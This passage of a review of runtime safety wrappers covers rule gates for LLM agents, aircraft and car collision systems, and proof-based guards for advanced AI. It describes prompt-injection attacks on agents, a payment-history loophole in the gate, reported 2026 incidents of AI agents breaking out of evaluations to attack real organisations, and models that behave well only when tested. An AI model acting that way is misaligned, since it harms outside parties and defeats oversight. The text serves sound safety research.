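| Rejected: no tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: covered all tools and could not be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
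| Rejected: appeared in too few runs | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in force | 10 | 5 |

Yu and colleagues switched off the checks for a separate batch of candidates to see what the checks contribute. The compiler then produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. A more powerful language model didn't solve the problem. One of its airline rules required authentication before any tool could run, although the airline's agent has no tool for authentication.

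These checks establish that a rule can operate, but a rule that passes them may still not match the policy. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule against using the tool for changing flights, and it passed every check. But the airline lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, and upgrades use the same tool, so the rule blocks them too. Yu and colleagues had also written a set of airline rules by hand to check the compiled ones against. The handwritten set contained the same mistake, so the comparison could not reveal it.

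The last test is for rules that work but do the wrong thing. Software replays the rules over recordings of an agent that had no gate, and flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. This caught the rule about overdue bills. On another tool, the same condition refused none of 44 calls, so the engineers could remove half the rule and keep the rest. The test did not flag the basic economy rule.

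### What the gate may believe

When the gate is running, it takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent claims that the user has approved a payment, perhaps because of a planted document, the gate ignores the claim. Each approval also covers only one attempt. In one conversation, a booking failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate blocked the second attempt.

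The gate does trust the contents of database fields. One of its banking rules allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. A criminal who sent the user a small payment might therefore become an approved recipient. The benchmark's attacks can't add transactions, so the tests don't measure this risk.

### Accuracy and cost

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the agent. Without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the airline's database broke at least one of the 16 clauses in the handwritten set, compared with 2.6% with it. In the retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it, because the gate refused so many.

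The first of these figures depends heavily on the interpretation of one sentence in the policy, which requires the user's explicit "yes" before a change. Yu and colleagues take this to mean one "yes" for each change. If a single "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rate without a gate falls to 36.8%. The reduction is still large, but nearly half the apparent violations without a gate result from the stricter reading.

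They also compared the compiled rules with other ways of enforcing the airline's policy. One was their own version of a published design in which a second language model reads the whole conversation and judges each change.

| Enforcement on airline tasks | Preparation | Model calls during 250 conversations | Average success | Tasks solved in all five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
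| NOMOS rules | 40 model calls on own computers | 0 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Handwritten rules | Engineers' time | 0 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Rules compiled by a more powerful model | 40 model calls, $1.02 | 0 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Language model as verifier | Compiling a checklist | 347 | 47.2% | 38.0% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. With 50 tasks, NOMOS had a statistically clear advantage over no gate only on the measures that require two, three or four successes on the same task. The verifier and the gate did about equally well, but conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with the verifier and 21.3 with the gate. The gate takes about 3 millionths of a second per decision. With a verifier that the team ran on its own computers, the share of tasks solved in all five trials fell to 16%. On this evidence, the reasons to choose compiled rules over a good verifier are speed, cost and predictability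 rather than better results.

AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote some. With the compiled rules, successful attacks on banking tasks fell from 46.5% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. For tasks on the messaging service Slack, successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 90.5%. The rules let the agent write only to people and channels the user has named, but much of the work on Slack means acting on what somebody else posted.

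Yu and colleagues work for Corners, a company that has not released the compiler or the gate. They have published the rules, the handwritten set and their audits, so outsiders can check what the gate enforced but can't repeat the compilation.

### Rules, risk scores or a language model

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) present a system that decides which outside tools an agent may install and then which calls it may make. They compare three versions of the system, all given the same facts. In the first, a solver derives a decision from logic rules. The second uses heuristics, in the form of handwritten code with risk scores and thresholds. In the third, a language model receives the policy and the facts and outputs a decision.

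The test covered 16 tools, 8 of them malicious variants of real ones. The table shows how often each version was right as it received more evidence.

| Evidence about the tool | Logic rules | Heuristics | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plus its requests to the operating system | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Plus its effects in trial runs | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Plus its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

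A single tool changes these figures by 6 points, so they can't rank the three versions, but they do suggest that the evidence matters more than the mechanism. The source code made the results worse because it revealed powerful features in harmless administrative tools, and the policies treated those features as grounds for rejection. The scores also overstate how well the logic rules did, because they count restricted admission as admission and the rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions.

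All three versions then correctly judged each of 20 situations in which an agent used the tools. Ravindran and Deochake had developed the situations together with the rules, so they treat this as a check that the software does what they intended. They learned more by deleting rules. When they removed the heuristics' rules about combinations of calls, that version missed four dangerous workflows. In a typical dangerous workflow, an agent reads customer records and then updates a project on an outside website, and each step is harmless alone. A language model without the explicit rules got 15 of the 20 situations right, so it only partly made up for the rules missing from the policy.

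Ravindran and Deochake warn that writing their policy as executable logic rules does not prove that it is complete. If a rule is wrong or an exception is missing, the solver will derive the same wrong answer every time. They add that most of the effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules and finding the legitimate exceptions, and almost none into running the solver.

### Can people tell whether a rule is right?

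Reading the rules is a reliable way to catch such mistakes only if people are good at it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid, written in a temporal logic similar to the one for the water tank. For each set of rules, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey them all.

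Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues think people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This bias is a serious problem in safety review, where the purpose is to find plans that obey the rules and still do harm.

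Translating the symbols into indented English didn't make people more accurate, though they preferred the English. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The task was new to everyone, so engineers who check the same kind of system for years would probably do better. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 earlier papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested that on anyone but its own authors.

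Studies of simpler if-then rules show what makes them harder to read. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed readers much more than repeated conditions did. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that new concepts matter more than repetition. Its rules, about food and medicine for aliens, were invented so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In a student survey reported in *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), people made the most mistakes with an ordered list, where each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does.

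The finding about new concepts is a problem for compiled policies, which stay short by naming complicated conditions. One NOMOS rule blocks changes until the condition "action requested by user" holds. For most changes, the code treats this condition as met if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay", or point the agent to a document to act on. A reader would assume from the name that the user must have requested that particular action. In one test, the user had asked for an email, so the gate let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker wanted.

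### From 200 rules to 100,000

Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI questioned whether large rule sets stay readable, comparing 100,000 rules with a statistical network of 100,000 nodes. He noted that people can at least query the network for the probability of a given statement, which may not be possible with the rules. He also wondered how much transparency depends on the software people use to inspect a system.

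None of the experiments above comes near that scale. The longest specification in the capture-the-flag study had 49 symbols. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says that reasoning about a model becomes extremely hard as rules and conditions multiply, but that nobody had fully investigated which properties of a rule set cause the difficulty. According to *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), experts who used an interactive tool to explore rules looked at no more than one or two features at a time.

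One or two features may be enough for some questions. Suppose every rule in a gate can only block calls, and no rule can overrule another. A call then goes through only if it passes all the rules, so each rule's guarantee holds whatever the others contain. A nurse who wants to know whether the pump can exceed 6 units in four hours can read the dose cap and ignore the other 99,999 rules.

She can't tell from one rule whether the pump will ever deliver insulin, because that depends on all the rules together. Two rules may each block the tool that would satisfy the other, and the checks in NOMOS miss such a pair because they examine rules one at a time. Once some rules create exceptions to others, she can't tell when even the dose cap applies until she has found every exception to it. For a rule set that large, people need software to search for conflicts and exceptions, and they have to trust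 its results.

### Is an explicit error easier to fix?

Defenders of explicit rules reply that people can at least find and repair a mistake in a rule, which is much harder when the mistake is spread across a network's weights. The evidence for this is good when a rule blocks too much. *Think Before You Act* describes a compiler that runs its code on recorded calls and shows a language model up to 16 calls that the code rejected. After one round of corrections, the code rejected 1.4% of correct calls on new airline tasks, down from 11.3%.

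Critics answer that people still have to know what to forbid, which is the hard part. Fox's point about foresight applies, because a missing rule produces no rejections for anyone to review. Yu and colleagues found two gaps in their retail rules only because they audited calls that had gone through. They used another language model to check a sample of 160 changes from the airline and retail tests, and its verdicts differed from those of their handwritten rules on 77. In 30 of those cases, the model's verdicts were based on factual errors. In three, its verdicts were correct, and both the handwritten and the compiled rules had missed the violation, for example a refund to a card that the policy didn't allow. After the team added the two missing clauses to its handwritten rules, the measured rate of violations under the retail gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

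Repairs can also block ordinary tasks. An early set of Slack rules checked an argument called "recipient", which several of the guarded tools didn't have, so the check never blocked calls to those tools. Software found the mismatch by comparing names and substituted a broader condition. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

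The defenders are therefore right about errors that somebody has noticed, but noticing them is the difficult part, as the critics say. Explicit rules make some of this work routine, because software can test them for deadlocks and replay them over old conversations. For the rest, people have to examine what the gate allowed as well as what it blocked. The basic economy mistake suggests that the people who wrote the rules should not be the ones who do this.

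## How have wrappers performed in use, and how do they fail?

The wrapper with the best field record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. It keeps pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which happens when they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on something else. *Auto GCAS*, an account by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

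### How the F-16 system works

The monitor continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from a stored map. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery starts when the predicted path touches that profile. The fallback is always to roll the wings level and pull the nose up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The system does this at the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

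The last moment to start recovering comes much earlier at high speed. An aircraft pulling 5g at a steady speed *v* follows a curve with a radius of roughly *v*²/(4*g*), because gravity cancels about 1g of the pull. Coming out of a 60-degree dive, it loses about half that radius in height, or roughly 500 metres at 200 m/s and 1,150 metres at 300 m/s, plus whatever it loses during the roll. These figures are only a rough guide, but the height loss corresponds to the stopping distance of the car approaching a wall.

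In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft then dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the dive's average rate. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself.

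The cockpit voice and the instructor both gave correct warnings, but the warnings failed because the only person who could act on them was unconscious.

### Counting the saves

The highest official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also about to install a version on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

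Whether an event counts as a save depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The Air Force Safety Center credits a related system on the F-22 fighter with three saves, but Lockheed Martin definitely accepts only one of them, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* describes the undisputed save and one of the disputed ones. In the undisputed save, over Alaska in 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down at about 600 miles per hour, and the software pulled the aircraft out about 2,600 feet above the ground. In the disputed one, in 2016, the software only sounded a warning at 1,540 feet, and the pilot pulled up himself. The Safety Center counted it because he would probably have hit the water or gone below a 1,000-foot limit, though going below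 the limit would not in itself have destroyed the aircraft.

Some unconscious pilots also wake in time without Auto GCAS. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 that lacked the system, and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He woke after repeated calls from another pilot and landed safely, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). The same article lists two Taiwanese pilots who died after losing consciousness in 2020 and 2022. A few of the American saves might therefore have ended well anyway, though it seems very unlikely that most would have.

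More importantly, neither the Air Force's figure nor Lockheed Martin's comes with a count of needless interventions, or of crashes that a working system failed to prevent. After the Arizona rescue, Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the squadron that tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in the field. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but this is an estimate, not a measured result.

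### A human pilot is not a neural network

In all these cases, the opaque controller was a person. The monitor and the fly-up would work the same way if a network were flying, so the record is good evidence that a wrapper can identify the last safe moment to intervene on a real aircraft. It is much weaker evidence about how often a wrapper would have to intervene with a network, or what would happen afterward.

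Trained pilots rarely dive at the ground, and when they do, the cause usually passes within seconds, so Auto GCAS can return control to someone who is awake again and wants to avoid a crash. A network that dives because it has misread a camera image may dive again as soon as the wrapper returns control. The network might also fail in ways that pilots don't, and the system may not handle those failures because its designers studied decades of pilots' crashes.

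### A racing car with four learned drivers

Tests with learned controllers are mostly simulations. For *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues ran simulations and also drove a real one-tenth-scale car around a track in their lab.

Four controllers learned to steer. Two learned by imitating a conventional program, one a network that used a camera and the other a network that used laser distance readings. The other two, a network and a single table of weights, learned by reinforcement. None of the four encountered an obstacle in training. The fallback was a program that steers towards gaps.

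Twenty times a second, the wrapper computed every position the car could reach in the next second if its steering didn't change. If any of those positions overlapped a wall or a traffic cone, the fallback took over. The learned controller regained control only after 25 acceptable proposals in a row, which took 1.25 seconds.

The simulated car crashed in 93 of 1,440 runs, and the real car crashed in none of 80. The real car's result is less impressive than it sounds, given the share of time it spent under the learned controller. The runs below had no cones, and the figures for the real car come from the tests with more computing time per check.

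| Learned controller | Simulation, 0.5 m/s | Simulation, 1.0 m/s | Simulation, 1.5 m/s | Real car, 0.5 m/s | Real car, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 94% | 79% | 53% | 12% | 10% |
| Laser network, imitation | 99% | 95% | 44% | 24% | 14% |
| Laser network, reinforcement | 50% | 11% | 9% | 26% | 10% |
| Table of weights, reinforcement | 69% | 50% | 31% | 21% | 24% |

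On the real track, the fallback did at least 74% of the driving whichever controller was in use, so the 80 runs are mainly evidence that a gap-following program can get a small car around a small track. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would still be 3.7% per run. The wrapper was on in all the runs, real and simulated, so they don't show how many crashes it prevented.

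The neural network that He and colleagues monitored, which steers a taxiing aircraft, has been used only in a flight simulator. Their analysis found that the aircraft was much more likely to meet the 40-foot limit, which about half of the runs met, if it started to the left of the centre line than to the right. The cause could be the training images, the position of the camera or the steering program. A monitor would catch some of the bad runs from the right, but finding the cause would be better.

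### One fault that disables both

Redundancy is valuable only if the controller and its wrapper fail separately. Suppose the controller fails dangerously on one flight in 1,000 and the wrapper fails on one in 1,000 (the figures are invented). If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. But if a tenth of the controller's dangerous failures come from a computer that the wrapper also needs, both fail on at least one flight in 10,000. That is at least a hundred times as often, even though each part's own failure rate is unchanged.

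A case of this kind may have occurred on 6 January 2026, when an F-16 disappeared off Taiwan's east coast during a night mission. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had radioed that the mission computer was malfunctioning, so that he couldn't see his flight path or determine his altitude. The aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, and the air force asked the United States to speed up its installation. But NOWnews reports that Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told reporters that the system might not have helped because it takes its data from the same computer. If he is right, the fault would also have deprived the wrapper of the data it needed, but this is one expert's opinion and not the finding of an inquiry.

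Satellite navigation is another possible shared weakness, since Auto GCAS needs to place the aircraft on its terrain map. Air Combat Command's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* (2021) lists a degraded GPS signal and the pilot's fixation as the two contributing factors in a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020. Neither is a finding about Auto GCAS, so the crash doesn't count as a failure of the system. It does show that a position signal can degrade on the same flight on which a pilot stops paying attention to the ground. The signal problem may have caused the inattention, since Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes the pilot troubleshooting the navigation problem in flight.

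The problem gets worse when both parts are learned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey systems that use a learned model of their surroundings to predict the results of an action. In some designs, the same model proposes the action and scores it. They warn that shared data and internal representations then create common-mode failures, where one error affects both the proposal and the score. If such a model loses track of an obstacle behind a parked van, it will plan a route through the obstacle and rate that route as safe. They describe this as a property of the design and don't measure how often it happens.

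The usual remedy is a separate source of information, such as the second sensor that He and colleagues' monitor can use.

### A world that differs from the model

The safety theorem assumes that the machine moves as the monitor predicts. Tests with the small racing car measured what happens when it doesn't. Musau and colleagues had set the wrapper to look one second ahead because the real car could stop within about that time at speeds below 1.5 m/s. Friction in the simulator was quite different, and the simulated car needed a longer look-ahead, but they kept the setting at one second so the two sets of results would be comparable.

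Of the 93 simulated crashes, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two controllers that had learned by imitation. About 22% of the 240 runs in that group crashed, compared with 3% of the other 1,200. These crashes stopped when the team later made the wrapper look further ahead. The rule, the walls and the monitor's code were correct, but one number that suited the laboratory floor was wrong for the simulator.

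The repair was easy because someone could observe 53 crashes in simulation. On a road, a manufacturer would want to detect such a mismatch from the car's motion before the first crash, and Lin and colleagues' model monitor is meant to do this.

### When no correction is left

A wrapper can also detect danger correctly but only after a crash has become unavoidable, a situation robotics researchers call an inevitable collision state. Musau and colleagues' method for computing their car's reachable positions comes with a proof, but they acknowledge that the car can still enter such a state because nobody verified the fallback or the logic that switches to it.

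If the car needs 1.3 seconds to stop, a check that covers only the next second can show a clear path when it is already too late to brake. Simplex avoids this mistake by checking whether the fallback could still succeed. The published results don't separate crashes of this kind from other crashes.

A wrapper sometimes fails through no fault of its monitor or fallback. For example, a lorry may shed its load directly in front of a car that was keeping a sensible distance. A designer can widen the safety margin to allow for this, but a margin wide enough to cover everything that could fall off a lorry would prevent the car from driving at all.

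### When the fallback does the harm

Pulling over after a crash can cause further harm, although wrapper designs often treat a car stopped at the side of the road as safe indefinitely. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's November 2023 recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration explains that the software could pull a car out of traffic after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. In this case the software had classified the collision as a side impact.

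Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision. The manoeuvre was dangerous because a person was under the car, and the software had no information about that. Engineers usually prove that a fallback is safe against a list of hazards, and this hazard wasn't on the list.

The same caution applies to fallbacks that do nothing, such as switching off an insulin pump. An aircraft can't stop in flight, which is one reason Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after a few seconds instead of flying the rest of the mission.

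### Routes around the wrapper

Auto GCAS protects an aircraft only from hitting the ground. Preventing collisions in the air requires a second system, Auto ACAS, and Lockheed Martin and the Air Force have worked on combining the two. Combining them matters because a pull-up that avoids a hillside could take the aircraft towards another aircraft above it. Only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s have Auto GCAS, according to EurAsian Times, which cites the Air Force Safety Center.

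Software agents usually get past their wrappers through an overlooked channel or a misconfigured setting. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious cases in 2026. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an evaluation that should have isolated them. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that misconfigured evaluations had let Anthropic's models break into three real organisations.

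These incidents show that even specialist laboratories can be wrong about which calls reach the gate or what lies beyond it. They aren't evidence that a gate will let through a call that its rules forbid. An isolated environment is a simple wrapper in principle, since its one rule is that nothing gets out, but checking that rule means examining every connection the environment has, including those that engineers added for convenience and forgot.

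### False alarms, delay and the off switch

The racing car lost so much time to its fallback partly because the wrapper treated the steering as fixed for a full second. Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, so a car moving at 1 m/s with fixed steering will usually hit a wall within that second. The wrapper therefore took control even when the driver was about to turn and would have been safe. Predicting the turn would require predicting what the network would do next, which for the camera network means predicting what the camera will photograph. Musau and colleagues had no good way to do this.

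The method also overestimates the set of reachable positions because it covers them with boxes. Repeating the calculation in finer steps can shrink the boxes, but this takes time. When the team allowed 10 milliseconds per check, up to 1.7% of checks overran, or about one every three seconds. With 25 milliseconds, at most 0.07% overran, or about one every 70 seconds. Checks would probably overrun less often on an operating system designed for precise timing than on the ordinary Linux the team used.

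The F-16's designers sought to avoid false alarms from the start. Air Combat Command lists as one requirement that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so frequent interruptions would interfere with the mission and perhaps endanger them. Because the system waits until the last moment, it leaves little room for error in the map or the measured position.

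People who find a wrapper too intrusive may turn it off. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Preliminary Report: Highway HWY18MH010* (2018), the self-driving software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. The automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's maker, was also off whenever Uber's computer was in control. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to brake, but its software wasn't designed to alert her.

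Uber's reason had some basis, since a car that brakes hard for shadows can cause a crash behind it. But the decision removed the protection in every situation to avoid false alarms in some. A better response would have been to measure the false alarms and fix the monitor, or to keep the car off public roads until that was done.

A wrapper also has to be able to move the controls, which old equipment may not allow. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so connecting Auto GCAS to them requires new wiring and a special computer. FlightGlobal reports that the United States awarded Lockheed Martin a $138 million contract in 2021 that included this work, and that installation across the older fleet might not finish until 2028. Taiwan's defence minister has since promised to finish by the end of 2027, according to NOWnews, and the aircraft remain in service in the meantime.

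### What standards and the law accept

ASTM International has a technical standard for this design, F3269, which sets out how to use run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of a complex function on an aircraft. The taxiing monitor by He and colleagues is modelled on the November 2021 edition.

Hobbs and colleagues expect run-time assurance to offer a near-term route to certification, but using it doesn't by itself certify an aircraft. In commercial aviation, they write, developers have to show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. No practical number of test flights can establish a rate that low, so the argument for safety has to rest largely on proofs about the wrapper and on evidence that its parts fail independently. Running those parts on a shared computer is therefore a problem for certification as well as for safety in flight.

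Outside aviation, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2024. Among other arrangements, it covers using conventional, non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

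Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fallback is therefore an optional way to meet the robustness requirement, and having one doesn't excuse a poor model. If the insulin network often chose the wrong dose below the cap, its maker would still have to answer for the network's accuracy.

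These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as insulin pumps and other medical devices.

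## Could the approach work for very capable, general AI systems?

Auto GCAS uses one manoeuvre to prevent one danger. A general AI system that writes software, designs molecules and advises governments could do harm in many more ways, and people who examine its work may be unable to judge it. Some researchers nevertheless want to put a wrapper around such systems. The AI could stay opaque as long as everything it did had to pass a trustworthy check first. In most versions, the check is a mathematical proof, which the AI itself can supply.

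### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given the answer 83 and 97 can check it with one multiplication, however capable or honest its source is.

Formal proofs work the same way. Every step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed list of rules, so a simple program can check the steps one at a time. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

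In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, a program arrives with a proof that it has a stated property. Suppose an AI writes new software for the insulin pump. The software keeps a running total, *T*. It delivers a dose only if *T* plus the dose is at most 6, and then adds the dose to *T*. When a dose becomes four hours old, the software subtracts it. The property to prove is that the pump never delivers more than 6 units in four hours. The AI bases its proof on one statement:

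*T* equals the insulin delivered in the last four hours, and *T* is at most 6

The checker confirms three things:

1. The statement is true at the start, when *T* is 0 and the pump has delivered nothing for four hours.
2. It stays true after each dose, because the software refuses any dose that would take *T* above 6.
3. It stays true when a dose becomes four hours old, because the software then removes exactly that dose from *T*.

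Nothing else changes *T*, so the statement is always true. If the software subtracted each dose after three hours, step 3 would fail and the pump would keep its old software, whether the AI had made a mistake or was trying to poison the patient. For a large program, finding a suitable statement is the hard part, and the AI does it.

This guarantee depends on the same conditions as the original cap on doses, such as an accurate clock and a working motor. The checker must also be correct, and the hardware must run the program as written. If the AI can't find a proof, the checker will reject its program even if the program is safe.

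### Hardware that refuses unproven programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring such proofs before any powerful AI can run. Computer chips would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and secure hardware would enforce similar rules on drones, laboratories and factories. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and use drones to release the virus. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage.

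Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

They don't expect the finished programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would discover how to do a task, and its method would then be rewritten as ordinary code with a proof. The network could write that code itself, or researchers could extract it from the network's weights. The second route would require people or their tools to understand the network, which a wrapper was supposed to make unnecessary.

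### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues are more accepting of opaque models. They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in very capable AI, because a model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Their alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

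"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from a black-box simulator, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from people's intuitions to a complete account of everything humans might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Calling a system "verified" reveals little without these grades, because even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

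Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to show what theory can add to testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging for machines whose behavior follows known equations, but nobody has such equations for how people respond to advice.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

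The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on these ideas in 2024. ARIA (2025) described Safeguarded AI as a £59 million programme to show how to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI agents. One strand would develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, another the machine learning, and a third would try the results in practice.

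ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to the tools. Dalrymple's preferred test case became a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

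Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, gives a second reason for the change, which is that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This uses proofs differently, because the gatekeeper would have stood between a powerful AI and the world, while a verified firewall protects one target from attackers, including AI systems that no gatekeeper controls.

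### A guardrail that predicts harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates risk instead of checking proofs. Its "Scientist AI" would learn to explain the world without having goals in it. When another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

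A proof checker can be far simpler than the AI it checks, but the Scientist AI can't be, because it has to work out for itself what the action would lead to. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The wrapper would therefore contain a second very capable model, and people would need separate grounds for trusting that model.

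Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to provide those grounds. They would label training data so that the model distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training would never reward the model for what happens as a result of its answers, so it would have no direct incentive to steer events. They then prove that, under stated conditions,

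probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with similar training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

Those two numbers are invented, and the paper gives no measured values for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training doesn't reward such errors. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or dangers that the training data don't reveal. The paper also states what the labelling step must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

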